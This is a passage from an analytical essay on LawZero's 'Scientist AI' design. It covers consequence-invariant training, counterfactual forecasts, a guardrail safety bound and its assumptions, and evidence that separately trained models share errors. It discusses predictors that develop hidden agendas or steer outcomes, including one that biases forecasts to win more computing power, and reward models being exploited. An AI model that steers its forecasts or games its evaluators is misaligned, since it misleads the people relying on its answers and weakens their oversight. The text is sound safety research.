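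The June design limits this freedom by requiring the Explainer to include among its suggestions the truth of any claim recorded in the data. If somebody reports that the drug builds up in the liver, the Predictor has to evaluate whether it does. But the rule does not cover relevant facts that nobody has claimed.

The June paper also requires a training objective that reaches zero only at the Bayesian posterior for the fixed dataset. With such an objective, two networks could not bring the loss to zero merely by agreeing with each other. An implementation still has to meet this requirement, and the paper separately assumes that training gets close to the posterior.

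The Scientist AI proposal suggests blocking unwanted influence with a stop-gradient inside the Predictor. One loss would train the Predictor's beliefs about the past, and a second would train its forecasts while treating those beliefs as fixed. This is meant to prevent forecasting losses from selecting explanations for their downstream effects, which a property called consequence invariance rules out. Bengio and colleagues say they haven't yet analysed whether this construction meets their formal requirement. If one network produces both kinds of prediction, training the forecasts would still change the parameters it uses for the past. The stop-gradient also wouldn't affect which statements the Explainer chooses.

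### What LawZero has built and tested

None of the three Scientist AI papers reports an experiment in which the two components train together. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was underway and that they were testing each component at increasing scales. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the June paper, calls the safety case a formal argument that rests on assumptions and says the team proposes experiments to test those assumptions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also says the assumptions would benefit from empirical testing.

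LawZero's *Research* page lists an experimental study on a different question, whether existing language models can detect changes to their own activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. The researchers set some of these numbers to zero or added random noise to them while a model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often answered with perfect accuracy. The study is relevant to whether an AI system could tell that it is being trained, but it does not test a generator together with an estimator. The June paper is not on the page, so the page may not list all of LawZero's work.

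Some necessary parts also exist only as specifications. The June paper sets requirements for contextualization, the step that labels each training record as either an established fact or somebody's claim, but gives no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether a Predictor gives consistent answers when a statement is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes a claim from the fact that somebody made it. They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective to get early evidence, although the full design would train the Predictor from scratch.

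Those tests would reveal some misunderstandings of language, but a Predictor could pass them and still undervalue theories that are hard to compute. Researchers could test for this in a small artificial world with a few thousand theories, where they can calculate every likelihood exactly. They would train one inference machine on examples from the theories that the world model currently favours, and another on an equal number of examples from every theory. If the first setup more often eliminated a true theory that was hard to compute, the likelihood loop would be the probable cause.

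## What does training without feedback from consequences guarantee?

A Predictor that shared nothing with the Explainer could still learn to influence the world through its answers if its developers reinforced the answers that led to good results. LawZero's researchers therefore also require that no training update depend on the consequences of a deployed prediction. They call such training consequence-invariant.

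### What the rule forbids

Fornasiere and colleagues define consequence invariance in terms of utility functions, which assign a score to each possible outcome. The estimator, and every update to it, must be the same whichever utility function scores the downstream effects of its predictions. Suppose the estimator forecasts whether a new drug is safe, and one investor profits if the drug reaches the market while another profits if it fails. Training violates consequence invariance if replacing one investor's scores with the other's would change any update.

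The rule excludes several common practices:

- reinforcement learning on outcomes, such as rewarding a forecast because patients recovered after doctors acted on it
- training on the results of the system's own deployed outputs, even when the only reward is for accuracy
- choosing between saved versions, or between later models, by how well their deployment went
- planning, where the system simulates the effects of its possible answers and training favours those with good effects.

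The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalize it for wrongly forecasting a side effect, but not for causing one.

In the June 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a symmetry. They consider every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for all future tosses of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling the Predictor before an update gives the same result as relabelling it afterwards.

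Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The Predictor publishes a probability that the next step is to the right, and this forecast influences the direction. Any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 comes true, so announcing 0.7 makes the chance of a step to the right 0.7. A Predictor could steer the marker towards position 5 by announcing 0.7 whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 0.3 whenever it is to the right. But swapping left and right is a permitted relabelling, so a Predictor that respects this symmetry must treat position 3 as the mirror image of −3. If it announces 0.7 at −3, it must announce 0.3 at 3, whereas steering towards 5 requires 0.7 at both.

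Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not prevent steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they do not analyse. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because an untrained Predictor will almost certainly break it by making lopsided errors. They also say the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

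### Recording claims as claims

A Predictor could also pick up goals from its training data, because people write to persuade, sell and deceive. Contextualization is meant to prevent this. If someone wrote X, the dataset records as an observed fact that they wrote it. The truth of X stays latent, so the system has to infer it. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, it is true that Ptolemy wrote it.

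Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is a claim by default, with its source and date attached. Bengio (2025) put even the claims in scientific papers in this category in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Users then ask whether X is true, in the wording that the dataset reserves for facts, rather than what a person would write about X.

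Suppose a passer-by tells the onlooker that the neighbour is at home. He says this on 80% of evenings when she is at home and 20% of evenings when she is away. If the prior probability that she is at home is 0.5, his remark raises it to 0.8. Recording the remark in a dataset as a fact would raise it to 1.

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". In ordinary training, each copy makes the model more likely to repeat the claim, whereas with contextualized data, each copy is only evidence about the people who make the claim. This works if the Predictor learns who copied whom. If ten people repeat the passer-by's remark because they heard it from him, the odds that the neighbour is at home should stay at 4 to 1. A Predictor that treated all eleven as independent witnesses would put the odds at about 4 million to 1.

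Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to rely on facts because one fact can explain many claims. If a compound has a certain property, that fact explains the claims about it in laboratory reports, patents and textbooks. They list this as an assumption, and it is weakest where many sources share the same mistake.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A Predictor whose only objective is accuracy may still have more than one accurate answer. Suppose savers trust its published forecast of the probability that a bank will survive the month. If the forecast is below 50%, they withdraw their money and the bank has a 5% chance of surviving. Otherwise, the bank has a 95% chance. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would therefore both be accurate.

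Announcing 0.05 is accurate, because the bank then survives with probability 0.05. Announcing 0.95 is accurate too. The expected log loss for 0.05 is

−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 = 0.199 nats,

and for 0.95 it is the same, with the two terms swapped. Every other announcement scores worse (0.2, for example, scores 0.293). Accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether the Predictor should save the bank or ruin it. If 20 banks were in this position independently, there would be over a million equally accurate sets of forecasts.

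This is one form of the objection that oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) are underspecified. Something other than accuracy has to determine the answer, and in a neural network this factor could be an accident of training or a hidden preference.

Training on what happens after deployment can make things worse. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 or more now gives the bank a 99% chance of surviving, because savers become more confident. The expected loss for announcing 0.99 is 0.056, much lower than 0.199, so training that rewards accuracy after deployment would favour forecasts that save the bank, but only because survival had become the more predictable outcome. If ruin were 99% certain after a low forecast and survival 95% certain after a high one, the same training would favour forecasts that ruin the bank. Bengio warns that a system optimized to reduce its future errors could even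 bias its predictions so that engineers give it more computing power.

### Asking about answers the system might give

Fornasiere and colleagues propose a remedy from earlier work on oracles. During training, the estimator answers only counterfactual questions of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you were to output q?" In an ordinary question about a bank, a low forecast would count as evidence that the bank was weak. The counterfactual question is about what would happen if somebody set the forecast to q, whatever the state of the bank.

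For q = 0.2 the right answer is 0.05, and for q = 0.8 it is 0.95. Each question has one correct answer, so the estimator has no freedom to choose between outcomes. The choice passes to the Scaffold, the ordinary program code that surrounds the Predictor. The Scaffold looks for a forecast that would still be right after its release, which Bengio and colleagues write as

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

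Here Q is the Predictor's estimate that statement y is true given x, Q̃ is the released forecast, and "do" means that somebody sets the released forecast's value.

The bank forecast has two solutions, 0.05 and 0.95. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing between solutions without regard to their consequences, for example by picking the most uncertain one. That rule can't decide here, because both forecasts are equally uncertain. Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold choose the forecast with less predicted harm, provided its criteria are explicit and audited. This would save the bank, but the system as a whole would then be choosing an outcome. The advantage is that people can read the code that makes the choice.

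Some forecasts have no consistent value. Suppose the government rescued any bank with a low survival forecast, and high forecasts made banks reckless. A forecast under 0.5 could then lead to 95% survival, and any other forecast to 5%. The Scaffold would pick 0.5, the forecast with the smallest mismatch, with an error of 0.45.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to these counterfactual questions "remains an open problem". One difficulty is a lack of data. Before deployment, there are no records of how savers respond to this Predictor, and afterwards each bank receives only one forecast at a time. Bengio and colleagues suggest building toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. It is unknown how well those results would carry over to a banking panic.

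In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or does not affect anything. This also removes any reward for steering, but the answers can mislead people if someone publishes them. If the bank would have a 40% chance of surviving without a forecast, the right answer is 40%, but publishing it would start a run and cut the chance to 5%.

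Feedback can also return through later datasets, even without rewards. Suppose an earlier Predictor gave 100 small banks a 0.05 probability of survival, and about 95 failed. If the next dataset includes the failures but not the forecasts, the next Predictor will learn that small banks usually fail and give 0.05 again. The June design requires the Predictor to model released forecasts as causes, but this can correct the problem only if the dataset records those forecasts.

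### From honesty to a safety bound

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The June paper develops this into a theorem about the Predictor. Training moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, partly through statements the Explainer generates. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions.

Bengio and colleagues treat the posterior as honest because it has no policy about what to report. It can be uncertain or mistaken, but it does not adjust its answers to bring about a result. They then prove that the Predictor becomes cautious as training goes on, meaning that cases where it is confident and the posterior is not become vanishingly rare. For example, it should rarely output more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. This follows almost immediately from the proof's assumption that the Predictor approaches the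 posterior on the questions people ask. The Predictor can still be overconfident on rare questions.

A guardrail uses the Predictor to check the Predictor's own answers. The designer specifies a harmful event, H, and the Predictor estimates the probability p of H if an answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. For example, an answer that raises the probability of H from 0.001 to 0.002 increases the log-odds by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

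The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, raise the log-odds of H by more than an acceptable amount compared with a system that never answers. These log-odds are computed under the honest posterior. To cause a harm that needs many steps, such a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way.

To bound the chance that training produces one, Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are still random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

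probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

After training, at most a fraction C × R of the Predictors in each band are dangerous. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed C × R either. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1 and rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

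A simpler result needs no assumption about C or R, so it holds even if C is not small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the guardrail becomes as good as one that uses the posterior itself. However, this result does not guarantee protection at any particular point in training.

### What the argument assumes

| Assumption | Why the argument needs it | Support in the June paper |
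|---|---|---|
| The prior and the dataset are neutral, the data are informative, and at least one available theory is correct | Otherwise the honest posterior could itself mislead | Informal argument; deliberate manipulation of the data is out of scope |
| The Predictor understands factual statements as people intend them | Otherwise a true answer could be about the wrong thing | Informal argument and proposed tests |
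| The mechanisms behind past events also govern future ones | Forecasts rely on what the data reveal about the past | Assumed |
| The objective is zero only at the posterior, and training gets close to it | Accuracy | The first is a design requirement; the second is assumed |
| No training signal depends on consequences | Removes the direct push towards dangerous Predictors | Design requirement, hard to verify from outside |
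| Training includes enough questions about harm | The loss must register errors that the guardrail would make | Design requirement |
| R is small | Dangerous Predictors must be rare to begin with | Geometric argument |
| C is small | Training must not make them common | Informal argument |
| The guardrail would be good enough if it used the honest posterior | Small risks can add up | Left for each deployment to establish |

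Answers that each pass a guardrail can together create a much larger risk. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.05, and the system releases 500 answers that each raise them by 0.01. If the effects add, the log-odds rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. A risk of 1 in 100,000 becomes about 1 in 670, even though every estimate was honest and every answer passed.

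LawZero says the argument covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. Given those exclusions, LawZero's further claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety is too broad, since more accurate answers could help a malicious user. The June paper also leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when several Predictors interact.

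### Are dangerous Predictors rare after training?

Bengio explains the rarity argument with the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, a random player wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The June paper gives a similar example of a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the Predictor to miss the danger 100 times per user. If each miss had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the chance of 10,000 misses would be 10^−20,000.

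Bengio and colleagues present that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. It would be a poor assumption for a neural network, which uses the same parameters for every question. If one Predictor in 1,000 has a blind spot for slow manipulation, that single flaw can cause all 10,000 misses, and the chance of them all occurring together is one in 1,000. Similarly, a single Go program can produce all 100 good moves.

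A geometric version of the argument allows for some of this. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions matter for the harm. In a random direction, those 100 account for about 1% of the total squared error. If a Predictor is dangerous only if they account for at least 5%, the standard bound puts the chance of a dangerous direction below 10^−53. The paper's formula swaps the 1% and 5%, which gives about 10^−90 and makes dangerous Predictors look rarer than they are.

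The rarity comes from the 100 coordinated errors, which contribute a factor of about e^−120. Bengio and colleagues attribute it instead to the enormous number of questions a Predictor can answer, but adding harmless questions barely increases it. With a million questions, the same average error per question and the same errors on the critical 100, the required share falls from 5% to 0.05%, and the bound is about 10^−52.

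The safety margin is smaller than this low probability suggests, because the paper's refined bound multiplies the probability by the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm and by how much training might accidentally favour them. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithms of both factors to grow in proportion to the number of coordinated errors. If each factor reached e^60 in this example, the bound would be 1. They also note that harmful errors can be far less rare if they happen to lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

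A more basic objection is that accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them, so the rarity of dangerous Predictors before training is no protection by itself. The reply is that training finds accurate Predictors because the loss rewards accuracy, while nothing rewards harm. Comparing Predictors within a loss band also means that dangerous ones gain no advantage over the others from being accurate. This is a good answer to the worry that training selects directly for harm.

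The argument is less convincing if a network develops an internal goal that happens to help with prediction, because such a goal could be compact and still coordinate thousands of errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal would have to appear in the Explainer's explanations or cause a pattern of errors in answers about harm, a pattern they again argue is rare. They acknowledge that some of a network's internal beliefs may never be expressed in words. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk, and they claim only a partial solution.

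Researchers could partly test the claim that R is small by training many Predictors to a similar loss and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. R is especially hard to estimate for accurate Predictors because random initialization almost never produces one.

### Unique answers and short theories

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argued more directly that every question has a unique correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system could not choose a different answer in order to influence anyone. The question has to specify which forecast is released, because otherwise, as in the bank example, there are two consistent answers. Real training only approximates the correct answers, so the June theorem is meant to also cover the intermediate Predictors that training produces.

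They also argued that the prior would give more weight to honest theories than to those with hidden agendas. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior weight, an agenda that takes ten bits to describe divides that weight by 2^10, or 1,024.

That penalty is modest, about 6.9 nats, so a theory with an agenda would overtake its rival after roughly 700 records if it predicted each one 0.01 nats better. Sometimes it should overtake its rival, because some of the people who produced the data had hidden agendas. Bengio and colleagues argue in the June paper that this would make the guardrail more cautious, since a posterior that gives weight to a malicious agent also gives high probability to the harm that agent would do.

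The penalty applies only to theories. An agenda encoded in the Predictor's parameters is not one of the theories it weighs, so the prior does not penalize the agenda's length. The June paper treats that case as a departure from the posterior, so the argument again depends on R and C.

### Does a predictor stay a predictor?

A Predictor with no goals can still help to build an agent. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe a user who repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carries out the answers. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public users to factual questions, forbid questions about how agents behave, and have another copy of the system filter out dangerous requests. The training rule does not enforce these limits on use.

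Bengio and colleagues argue that the Scaffold can search the web, run code and conduct experiments while the Predictor stays disinterested. This is their reply to another possible objection, that a system which never acts will lose out to systems that do. With such a Scaffold, the full system may be an agent, but its goals are in code that people can inspect.

The boundary is harder to maintain when the Scaffold contains learned parts. Bengio and colleagues say a component trained to choose tools should be judged only by whether it improves the training objective. This seems safe for looking up a boiling point, but if a tool can change the world, such as by sending an email to an expert, the component could improve its score by influencing the expert's reply. They accept that training the Predictor itself through such interactions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove,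 and they leave the safety of agentic Scaffolds to future work.

### Does the bound cover drift?

The theorem bounds the probability that the finished Predictor is dangerous. A Predictor can be badly wrong without being dangerous in that sense, so the theorem does not show that an Explainer and a Predictor trained together will avoid drift. The bound also has no term for the Explainer. Any effect the Explainer has on the Predictor's training is included in C, which nobody has measured.

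Consequence invariance doesn't prevent drift either. When the coin-tossing sampler flattens the lamp's estimator, no update rewards either network for the consequences of its predictions, so the training still satisfies consequence invariance.

The training objective would rule out drift only at the end of perfect training. Before then, the Explainer's choice of statements affects what the Predictor learns, and the paper does not analyse how errors in that choice would affect the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues exempt the generator from the estimator's standard of neutrality, which may be reasonable after training but is risky during joint training. If developers rewarded the Explainer for arguments that users liked, its effects on people would influence which statements the Predictor trained on. The whole process can be consequence-invariant only if the Explainer is also trained without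 feedback from consequences.

The latent statements could also drift in meaning. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule this out, though he had arguments against it. For example, "X is true" could come to mean "most experts believe X". If experts are right 95% of the time, the two meanings give the same answer in 95% of cases, and a test on 30 random cases would have a 21% chance of missing the difference.

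Bengio and colleagues argue in an appendix that a statement whose meaning had drifted in this way would fit poorly with measurements, translations and contradictory claims, and that only drift coordinated towards a particular harm would be dangerous. Their argument is informal, and they give no bound on how far the meanings could move.

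## Do separately trained components make independent mistakes?

A developer can train the sampler and the estimator on separate data, with no gradients passing between them, and the two can still make the same mistakes. Suppose nobody knows the lamp's true likelihoods, so the developer writes a simulator to produce training data. The developer guesses that the lamp is on for 80% of the evenings when the neighbour is at home. The simulated timer then has to turn the lamp on for 40% of the evenings when the neighbour is out, so that the simulated lamp is on as often as the real one.

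Each network trains alone on its own batch of simulated evenings. The estimator learns likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4, and the sampler learns the matching posteriors, 0.667 for a lit lamp and 0.25 for a dark one. The true posteriors are 0.75 and 0.125, but the pair still passes the consistency check and fits the logbook. Both networks learned the simulator's error, but this isn't drift because neither influenced the other.

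Networks can also share a pretrained model, a text corpus, an architecture or a developer's assumptions, such as the prior.

### How often errors coincide

Suppose the sampler and the estimator each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of questions. If the estimator misses 60% of the questions the sampler gets wrong, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, twelve times as many.

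| | Independent errors | Estimator errs on 60% of the sampler's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 3% |
| Networks disagree | 9.5% | 4% |
| Sampler's errors that a comparison reveals | 95% | 40% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.28% | 3.1% |

The dependent pair disagrees less often, so a developer who looked only at disagreements would prefer it.

Hard questions can produce this pattern even if the networks share nothing else. Suppose each network errs on 41% of the hardest tenth of questions and 1% of the rest, or 5% overall. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both networks are wrong on about 1.7% of all questions, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected under full independence. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly describes each language model's tendency to err on a question as a combination of a factor common to all the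 models and noise specific to that model.

### Errors in the same direction

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but two networks that give probabilities can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose the sampler gives "at home" a probability of 0.825 when the lamp is lit, which is too high. If the estimator puts the likelihood of a lit lamp at 0.84 for "at home" and 0.36 for "away", its posterior for "at home" is 0.7, which is too low. Prior times likelihood divided by the sampler's probability is then 0.51 for "at home" and 1.03 for "away". These ratios differ, so the pair fails the consistency check. If the estimator's likelihoods are instead 0.99 and 0.21, its posterior is 0.825, the same error as the sampler's. Both ratios are then 0.6, and the pair passes.

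More generally, suppose each network's error in log-odds has a typical size of s, and the two errors have correlation ρ. The consistency check depends on the difference between the errors, which has a typical size of s√(2(1 − ρ)). That is 1.41s for independent errors, 0.63s when ρ = 0.8 and zero when ρ = 1. The check cannot detect the average of the two errors, whose typical size grows from 0.71s to s as ρ rises from 0 to 1.

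### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, a software engineering method, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. The method's reliability calculations assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

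Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. On a further million tests, six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

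Knight and Leveson counted any wrong value among a program's 241 outputs as a failure, so programs that failed together had not necessarily made the same error. Programs with the same fault also didn't always fail together. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. This fault caused more than one of their programs to fail on the same test only eight times. Another fault, a missed case in checking whether three points lie on a line, caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

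Knight and Leveson tested one small problem and did not claim that the result would hold for every program. Proponents of N-version programming criticized the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 had failures on exactly the same tests. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

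Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. One very bad program accounted for over half of the single-program failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. But 32% of the possible trios still failed, on about 416 tests each on average and never on more than 419. This suggests that voting removed the failures unique to one program and left a set of failures that several programs shared.

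### Shared pretraining

Neural networks that start from the same pretrained model are a closer parallel to a sampler and an estimator. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text drawn from a common corpus. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times as a reward model for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

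The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They differed when one was used to pick the best of many candidate responses. Reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated the chosen responses, while those from other runs scored them much lower. Averaging the scores of five reward models therefore worked better when each came from a different pretraining run. In a summarization task, summaries chosen this way beat ordinary ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the five differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

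Five reward models from different pretraining runs still had errors in common. When a language model was trained to maximize their average helpfulness score, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models can all extrapolate wrongly in the same way on responses far from the preference data.

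They first scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they scored them again with a language model that had not seen those data, they found more exploitation of the reward models.

In practice, separately trained components often share a starting point. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, for example, the sampler began as a copy of the frozen language model that scored its samples.

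### Language models from different companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, which is closer to measuring errors in the same direction than counting how often they both fail. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so on 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

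On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture by 7.6. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even after adjusting for developer and architecture. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because errors they shared with the grading model counted as correct. Likewise, an estimator that shares a sampler's errors would assign high likelihood to the sampler's bad hypotheses.

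Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A tempting option may mislead even models with no training data in common, but a majority vote is wrong whenever most models choose the same wrong option, whatever the reason.

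Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, converted such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In one study, ten language-model judges each chose the better of two responses. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never provide more evidence than about 4.9 independent judges (1/0.206).

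The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, although the three judges came from different companies and were each 91% to 93% accurate. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In the earlier example, the estimator errs on 60% of the sampler's errors, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58, so the example is plausible.

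Averaging more draws from the same network removes random scatter but leaves bias, which different networks can share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average for the question. But the errors in different models' averages had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this shared error.

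### What this evidence says about samplers and estimators

None of these studies measured how often a sampler and a likelihood estimator err together. Within each study, the programs, reward models or judges all did the same job. A sampler works from observations to hypotheses and an estimator works from hypotheses to observations, which might make their errors less alike. The studies show that separate development is not enough to establish independence, but the correlations they found can't be assumed to hold for a particular sampler and estimator.

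In simulation-based science, the two networks usually share a simulator. Radev and colleagues suggest the posterior network can act as a "critic" of the likelihood network by rejecting its unlikely simulations. This could expose errors that only the likelihood network makes, but not the 0.8/0.4 error, which both networks would have learned from the simulator.

Mishra and colleagues found extra bias with a learned likelihood, but it can't be attributed to shared errors alone, because a learned likelihood also has its own errors. A cleaner experiment would train several samplers and estimators on a problem with known answers, vary what each pair shares, and compare their errors case by case.

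### When coinciding errors are harmless

Two accurate networks must agree on most questions, and they can be wrong together even when neither is flawed. Suppose the sampler and the estimator both have the correct posteriors for the lamp, and each guesses the more probable hypothesis, which is the best either can do. Both guess wrong when the neighbour is away with the lamp on (15% of evenings) or at home with it off (5%). They are therefore wrong together on 20% of evenings, five times the 4% that independent errors would give.

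*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, well above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Some of this correlation could be harmless in the same way. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both miss by 70 percentage points. The harmful errors are shared departures from the correct probability. Labelled evenings can distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. If a pair gives "at home" a probability of 0.9 when the lamp is on, the labels will show that "at home" is correct on only 75% of those evenings.

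A pair of judges with a higher correlation can also share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues' figures imply that two of the three frontier judges were both wrong on about 5% of comparisons, while two open-weight judges, with an accuracy of about 66% and a correlation of only 0.20, were both wrong on about 16%. The frontier pair is more reliable, although comparing its answers would reveal a smaller share of each judge's errors.

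### Making the components more different

| Change | Shared errors it can reduce | What may stay shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain each network separately | Quirks of one pretraining run | Corpus and architecture | Another pretraining run |
| Use different data sources | Mistakes in one source | The pretrained model, and mistakes the sources copied from each other | Less data for each network |
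| Use different model classes | Limits of one architecture | Data and hard cases | One class may be less accurate |
| Compute exactly where possible | One network's approximation errors | Prior, simulator and other assumptions | Slow, and often possible only on small problems |

Separate pretraining has the most direct support, from the reward-model experiments, but Eisenstein and colleagues call it expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs in which several reward models share a backbone, but these keep the shared part that limited diversity among reward models.

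Splitting only the fine-tuning data separates the models less. Eisenstein and colleagues describe earlier work that trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset. One was used to train a language model and the other to evaluate the result. Both reward models started from models pretrained on the same data, so the second may have missed some of the first one's errors. Splitting the data in half also increases each network's random error by roughly 40%.

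The evidence is mixed on whether different kinds of models make more independent mistakes. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared models of similar accuracy and found that their errors became less correlated as their training methods diverged. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, the error correlation was 0.67 within a model family and still 0.53 between families. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation was almost the same for frontier judges from the same company (0.40) as for those from different companies (0.42).

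Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones did increase independence, raising the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six frontier judges and 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok trio. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges had little advantage, the mixed panel did best.

Exact computation removes one network's approximation errors without training anything new. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compared neural posteriors with those from a slow, trusted Markov chain method. The results were nearly identical when the simulator was right and differed considerably when it was wrong, so the comparison can reveal a network that has failed on unfamiliar data. It can't confirm that the simulator is right, since exact computation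 would also return 0.667 in the 0.8/0.4 example.

Developers need cases with trusted answers to tell whether any of these changes worked. If two components each have a 5% error rate, 400 such cases should produce about one joint error if their mistakes are independent, and about twelve for the dependent pair in the first table. A few hundred cases are therefore enough to detect strong dependence at these error rates, but very reliable components require far more. If each errs once in 10,000 cases and their mistakes are independent, they should make a joint error once in 100 million cases, and confirming a rate that low would take about 300 million cases without a joint error. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be this reliable.
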